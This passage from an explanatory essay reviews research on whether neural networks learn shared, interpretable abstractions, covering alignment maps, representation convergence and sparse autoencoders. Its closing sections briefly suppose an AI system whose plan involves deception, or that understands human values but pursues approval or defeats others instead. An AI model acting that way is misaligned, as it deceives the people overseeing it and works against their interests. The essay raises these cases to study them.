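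The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran experiments with non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. In one experiment, they trained small networks to use one of two algorithms for the same logical task. One algorithm evaluates "(p and q) or (q and r)" as written, and the other evaluates "q and (p or r)". In the second layer, the algorithm the network had learned scored almost perfectly with linear maps, while the other scored only about 0.75 or 0.65. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly. Because the experimenters knew which algorithm each network had learned, this is strong evidence that the problem arises in practice.

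The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, since they don't solve the task, but the experiments suggest that the problem extends to them. On the task of comparing two pairs for equality, a network with random weights reached an accuracy of over 80%. Sutter and colleagues also tested four language models from the Pythia suite, which are very small by current standards (31 to 410 million parameters). Given a sentence in which Ann and Ben find a map and Ben gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained versions of all four.

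A third algorithm for the equality task, which begins by copying the first object, scored only about 50% with every kind of learned map. A map trained on 1,000 examples fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but one trained on 1,280,000 examples never exceeded 55%, even on its training examples. The map guaranteed by the theorem was probably too complicated for the reversible network to represent.

### Restricting the map or testing it on new inputs

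Sutter and colleagues call their result a dilemma because linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted maps find variables that the network doesn't use. They suggest keeping the map linear when there are good reasons to expect a linear encoding. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, while a large non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers could not formalize that intuition. A linear map's accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map can compute part of the answer itself.

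Another response is to test the map on different kinds of input. In the main experiments with Pythia, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on new names, they could no longer find an alignment with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. So a non-linear map can be informative if it has to generalise.

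But not every test on new inputs is demanding enough. The equality task was also tested on new random numbers, and the untrained network still scored over 80%, probably because equality is a simple rule that the map can learn by itself and then apply to any numbers. Names probably leave more room for memorising. A test therefore needs inputs on which the map can't succeed by itself, and applying the same map to an untrained network is a useful check. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search with a general invertible map and scores it on new interventions, but whether that rules out maps that succeed by themselves depends on how the new interventions differ from the old ones.

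Researchers had a similar debate earlier about probes, since a powerful probe can compute a variable that the network never computed. They proposed subtracting the accuracy a probe can get by memorising, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe. All of these could be applied to alignment maps, but according to Sutter and colleagues, the debate about probes was never settled. It's hard to say how much complexity is too much. A rule against maps that take longer to describe than the algorithm they are supposed to find could exclude even rotations, since a rotation of 1,000 activations has 499,500 adjustable numbers, while the algorithm for adding three numbers fits on one line.

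### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They looked for each variable in a group of whole neurons, without first rotating or transforming the activations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two inputs. One can compute XOR in many ways, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

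They also worked in the other direction, first looking for circuits (parts of the network that compute XOR even when everything else is removed) and then interpreting the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but this effect levelled off after four gates. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few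 layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably make the problem look worse than it is. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, as expected if a network passes a variable from layer to layer. It is more serious that different algorithms fit the same network, but this may be partly due to the tasks, since two binary inputs give only four cases (apart from noise) in which two algorithms could disagree. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear.

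Whether an explanation must describe how a network actually works depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Critics of distributed alignment search argued that its activation swaps can change a network's output through a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misdescribes how the network works. Defenders replied, among other things, that people can still use the explanation to predict and control the network's behaviour. But predicting and controlling behaviour isn't enough to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about the concepts a network actually uses.

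*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes several familiar failures to the fact that many explanations can fit the same data equally well. These explanations can make arbitrarily different predictions on new inputs, and the one a researcher finds may depend on small choices of method. The more explanations a researcher considers, the more likely they are to find a false one that happens to fit. Non-linear maps cause trouble because they greatly enlarge the set of candidates. The paper acknowledges, however, that its use of statistical ideas is so far only an analogy, because nobody has formulated interpretability as a precise problem of statistical inference.

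### The same information in an unusable form

The theory of natural latents has a similar weakness, because it measures how much information a variable contains but does not account for how that information is encoded. In the extreme case, a one-way permutation of X keeps all the information about X in a form that nobody can decode in practice. Two systems can therefore have the same information without having the same usable concept.

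This also happens outside cryptography, in untrained networks. If no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, every layer contains all the information in the input. Suppose the input is X₁, the readings of five sensors on the gas box, and X₂ is the readings of the other five. The activations then mediate between X₁ and X₂ just as well as X₁ itself does, so by the translatability theorem they determine the temperature as closely as X₁ does. The theorem therefore gives the same result for a network that has learned about temperature and for one that has learned nothing. Training changes how easily the later layers can use the information.

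Wentworth accepted this objection in 2023, when he said that the representation of abstractions had become his main focus. One possible remedy is to count only the information that a reader with limited abilities can extract. Suppose two activations hold independent fair bits. Together they contain one bit of information about their XOR. But a reader that can only take a weighted sum of the activations and convert it into a probability does best by always outputting 0.5, so it extracts no information. A slightly more powerful reader, with a few extra neurons, extracts the whole bit.

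The result therefore depends on the choice of reader, just as the result of an alignment search depends on the choice of map. For a single network, the obvious reader is the network's own later layers, since a variable they can't use has no effect on the output. For translation between two minds, the reader is the other mind.

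## Whether different neural networks learn the same abstractions

A method now called model stitching tests whether one neural network can use what another computes. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, trained only a simple linear map between them, and checked whether the combined network still classified images well. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), it did when one network was trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of scenes, and early layers were easier to swap than later ones.

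Stitching tests whether networks share usable features. Other experiments test whether two networks place the same inputs close together (similar geometry), or whether a feature affects both networks' outputs in the same way (the same causal role). Two networks can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that networks can be functionally compatible even when their internal representations don't line up.

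*Convergent Learning* (Li et al., 2015) compared individual neurons across separately trained vision networks and found that the networks shared some features but not others. Groups of neurons often covered the same subspace in different networks, but the individual neurons in those groups didn't match. This is another example of the gear problem, because the networks shared information but divided it differently among their neurons.

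A small mathematical task gave a similarly mixed result. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine two elements of a group, such as two reorderings of five objects. One can do this by turning each reordering into a matrix and multiplying the matrices. The 120 reorderings have seven basic families of such matrices. They concluded that all the networks used this method, but that which families a network learned, and in what order, depended on its random starting weights. This fits claim 1a, which allows different learners to pick different subsets of a small shared set. It also means that studying one network doesn't reveal which features another will use. Stander and colleagues later studied the same kind of network and described a different algorithm, so the shared method is also in dispute.

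### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is that networks with different architectures, objectives and types of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. Their main evidence concerns geometry. They take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each pair they find the 10 nearest pictures according to the vision model and the 10 nearest captions according to the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

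score = average over pairs of (number of shared neighbours) / 10

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more alike.

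They support the hypothesis with an idealised learner that sees pairs of observations and has to tell whether the two occurred close together in time. Its best strategy is to give observations a and b vectors whose dot product is

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If cups and saucers occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 4. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for sentences, so both learners arrive at the same dot products. Colours behave roughly this way. Their co-occurrence in images and in text gives similar layouts, and both resemble how people perceive colours.

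Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. It is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech" or to describe a total solar eclipse fully in words. Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that models align only as far as their inputs share information.

Even perfect convergence of this kind would leave an important part of the natural abstraction hypothesis untested. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product the same, so two models could have identical similarities even if one had separate directions for the gear's speed and temperature and the other had only mixtures of the two. The theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) has the same limit, because it gives conditions under which models trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation only up to a rotation. The paper's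 text encoder, with 109 million parameters, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger, which suggests that the training objective matters more than scale alone.

### Scores that rise without any similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. One reason is that wider models represent each sample with a longer vector. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in another, and its score for unrelated random vectors grows with the ratio of vector length to the number of samples. The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more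 layers to compare. Two models with 2 layers each allow 4 comparisons, while two with 128 layers each allow 16,384.

Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, repeat the entire search for the best layers, and do this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold

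Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on their distances or on the overall shape of the space. The conclusion about overall shape may be slightly too strong, since 0.45 is still a moderate correlation.

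*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It connects each model's representations of the samples into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with the models' ability. When a shared neighbour or link counted only if the distance was similar in both models, the trend flattened both locally and globally.

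The tree is less global than it may appear. The link from a sample to its single nearest neighbour always belongs to the shortest tree, so at least half of the links are local. The distance test can also be very demanding. The credit for a shared link is

exp( −|log(length in model 1 / length in model 2)| / τ )

after rescaling the lengths in each model. A 10% difference in length leaves 91% of the credit when τ is 1, but less than 0.01% when τ is 0.01. Failing the strictest versions is therefore weak evidence against a shared geometry. The results do support the narrower point that agreement about which inputs belong together is more robust than agreement about how far apart they are.

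### Larger collections and better captions

With only 1,024 pictures, two models may share a neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues ran the same queries on larger collections. With 15 million pictures, the score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for a single neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In a large collection, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just a flaw in the measure.

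A score of 0.008 is far below what a shared representation would produce, though it is still about 12,000 times what chance would give for 15 million pictures. (Koepke and colleagues report about 800 times, which fits a collection of one million.) The score remained stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. For 15 million pictures, that means 150,000 neighbours, which is more like a broad category than a precise concept.

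Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the upward trend. They evaluated 55 models and fitted a line to the ones in the original study. This line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than those models' own average did on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this failure to the captions. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision model and measured the correlation between alignment and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

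| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short captions from CC3M, written by a model | 0.26 |
| Short, noisy captions from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Detailed captions from DOCCI, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The last row suggests that the quality of the captions matters more than their length. The correlation was 0.73 for a test of science questions but not significant for a test of mathematics, as one might expect if pictures and text mainly share information about visible things. However, these experiments again used 1,024 pictures and 10 neighbours, so they support the trend for coarse similarity but don't address the objection about fine detail.

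Herbst and colleagues also report that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. The separately trained models scored higher than CLIP, which was trained specifically to match pictures with captions, but lower than a newer model that was also trained on pictures and captions and is among the best at finding the right picture for a caption. The score therefore seems related to usable shared information but doesn't measure it directly.

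Richer captions don't completely close the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for the ImageNet pictures and compared how pairs of models rank the distances between all the items. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, and reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that the modalities agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Their figures partly conflict with this, because agreement reached 77–85% of the level for two vision models on the order within a category, and about 84% on the layout of whole categories.

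### Translating embeddings without paired texts

All of these measurements require knowing which caption belongs to which picture. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) presents a method that does not need such pairs. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a whole text, and each model has its own space of embeddings. The method takes embeddings of some texts from one model and embeddings of different texts from another, and learns to translate between the two spaces. Its two main constraints are that the translated vectors must be hard to distinguish from real ones, and that translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original.

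The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means the same direction) to the second model's actual embedding. For some pairs of models, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their texts without an error.

Successful translation without pairs is stronger evidence for shared geometry than a nearest-neighbour score, because it requires the two clouds of points to have the same irregularities in the same arrangement. Two perfectly round clouds could be matched in any orientation, just as the ball's position on the table could be described along any pair of perpendicular directions. The translated vectors also kept enough information for someone to infer what the hidden documents were about, which is relevant to whether the encoders share usable features. But text encoders are trained for similar tasks on similar text, and Koepke and colleagues warn that results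 of this kind come from restricted settings. They give the example of matching pictures to words without pairs, which researchers have tried on datasets with only 100 classes.

### Features found with sparse autoencoders

Similar geometry doesn't show that two networks divide the world into the same variables. To check whether they do, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that such methods assume the shared description of the world is itself sparse, meaning that only a few of its variables are active at any time.

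This assumption can remove the rotation problem. Suppose the ball on the table is displaced horizontally or vertically, but never both, so that its positions form a cross. Describing each position takes only one non-zero number in horizontal and vertical coordinates, but two in diagonal coordinates. Two learners that prefer sparse descriptions will therefore choose the same axes. If the world is sparse in this sense, that would help explain why concepts are discrete, as claim 1b requires.

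In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan and colleagues (2024) paired features that were active on the same words in different language models, then compared how the features were arranged in each model. The arrangements were more similar than for random pairings, especially in the middle layers. This is evidence that the models have corresponding features arranged in similar ways, but it doesn't establish that paired features do the same thing in both models.

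In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. A mismatch between the features found in two networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks learned different concepts. The features that recur are better candidates for natural abstractions than the rest, although they may just be the easiest to find.

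There is less evidence about whether matched features play the same causal role in different models. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, took a direction that changes one model's behaviour, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and used a learned map to translate it into another model. Adding the translated direction changed the second model's behaviour as intended. This evidence is causal rather than correlational, but it covers only a few behaviours, and the map must be trained on data from both models. Interchange interventions could test more precisely whether a matched feature plays the same role in both.

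### Shared human data as a rival explanation

The networks in these experiments may agree because almost all learned from photographs and text that people produced. Many also have similar architectures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

Philosophers have a related worry about what a shared representation refers to. A state that is active for dogs might represent dogs or pictures that someone would caption "dog". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem and argues that measures of correlation can't solve it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different modalities align, but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the probability distribution of events in the world isn't a representation, so representations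 can't converge to it.

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) describes how vision networks trained to recognise objects predict a substantial part of the activity in a macaque's visual cortex, with early layers matching early visual areas and later layers matching later ones. Macaques don't use human language, so language can't be the whole explanation for the similarity. But macaques see the world at about our scale, and the networks' architecture may favour similar solutions, so the match is only limited evidence that different systems generally learn the same abstractions.

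Dittrich and Kinne propose an experiment to separate the explanations. It would keep the architecture and basic data fixed, and vary only how conditions such as lighting or viewpoint change during training. If shared data, tasks and architecture are enough to explain the similarity to brains, that similarity should depend only on ordinary task accuracy. If changing conditions favour stable features over shortcuts, they predict that networks trained under the kinds of change the animal experienced will be more similar to its brain, even at equal accuracy.

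None of the studies above rules out the shared-data explanation. A more direct test would be to train networks on measurements that people neither selected nor described, at a scale people don't perceive, and check whether the networks' features still translate. The explanation matters less in practice for a network that learns from human data, because its concepts may be readable whether they come from nature or from people.

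### Direct tests of natural latents

The experiments so far measure similarity between networks but don't check the conditions that are supposed to produce it. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues in 2023 that he had run fairly simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. He didn't publish them, and they concerned information at a distance rather than mediation or redundancy. No published experiment seems to have measured both mediation and redundancy for the variables inside a trained network.

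*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) comes close to measuring Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition. In a standard vision network, a random 20% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer were enough to classify a different set of pictures almost as accurately as the whole layer. The effect was stronger in a network trained to resist images altered to mislead it, which fits the argument that robustness favours redundant information. But the experiment measured redundancy across neurons, while Wentworth and Lorell's condition concerns parts of the world. It also didn't check whether anything mediates between those parts.

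A direct test might use the left and right halves of photographs as the two observables. It would measure how well each half predicts a feature taken from a network, and how much information the halves still share once that feature is known. The first measurement is fairly easy. The second is hard because the halves also share lighting, colours and camera settings. A feature for "dog" would leave most of this shared information unexplained, so one would have to test a large bundle of features together. The theory would gain support if bundles with low errors on both measurements could be recovered from other networks more reliably than bundles with high errors.

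### What convergence would give alignment

If networks shared usable features, researchers could identify a concept in one system and look for it in the next instead of starting again. They could then read a system's internal variables, and not just its answers, to check, for example, whether its plan involves deception. Similar geometry alone wouldn't be enough, because a rotation can mix "deception" and "politeness" while preserving all the distances, and researchers couldn't tell from a mixed variable whether a plan was deceptive or polite.

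Convergence might also let researchers define a system's goal using a concept the system has already learned. In a 2022 post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*, Wentworth suggested finding the part of a system that searches for ways to achieve a target, and replacing the target with the system's own concept of what people want. This requires that the system has a separate search part and a concept of what people want, and that researchers can recognise that concept.

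A system can learn a concept without adopting it as a goal. In the pixel game, system A may learn the categories "rim" and "inner square" to predict B's moves, and then use them to defeat B. An AI system could likewise understand human values very well and treat them only as facts about people. Training it with human approval may not fix this, because approval and real benefit may both be natural concepts, and if they coincide in every training example, the system may adopt either as its goal.

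Human values may also not be a natural abstraction. People disagree about them, and some may resemble Yudkowsky's example of "easy to understand", which depends on how a particular mind works. But modeling what people care about would help a system predict them. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share distinctions that match human judgments, including subtle ones, but these are judgments about pictures and descriptions. Agreement about values would have to be much more precise. A system could match human judgments about clear cases of harm and still rank the unclear ones differently, and a hard search for the best plan is likely to lead to plans that fall among the unclear cases.
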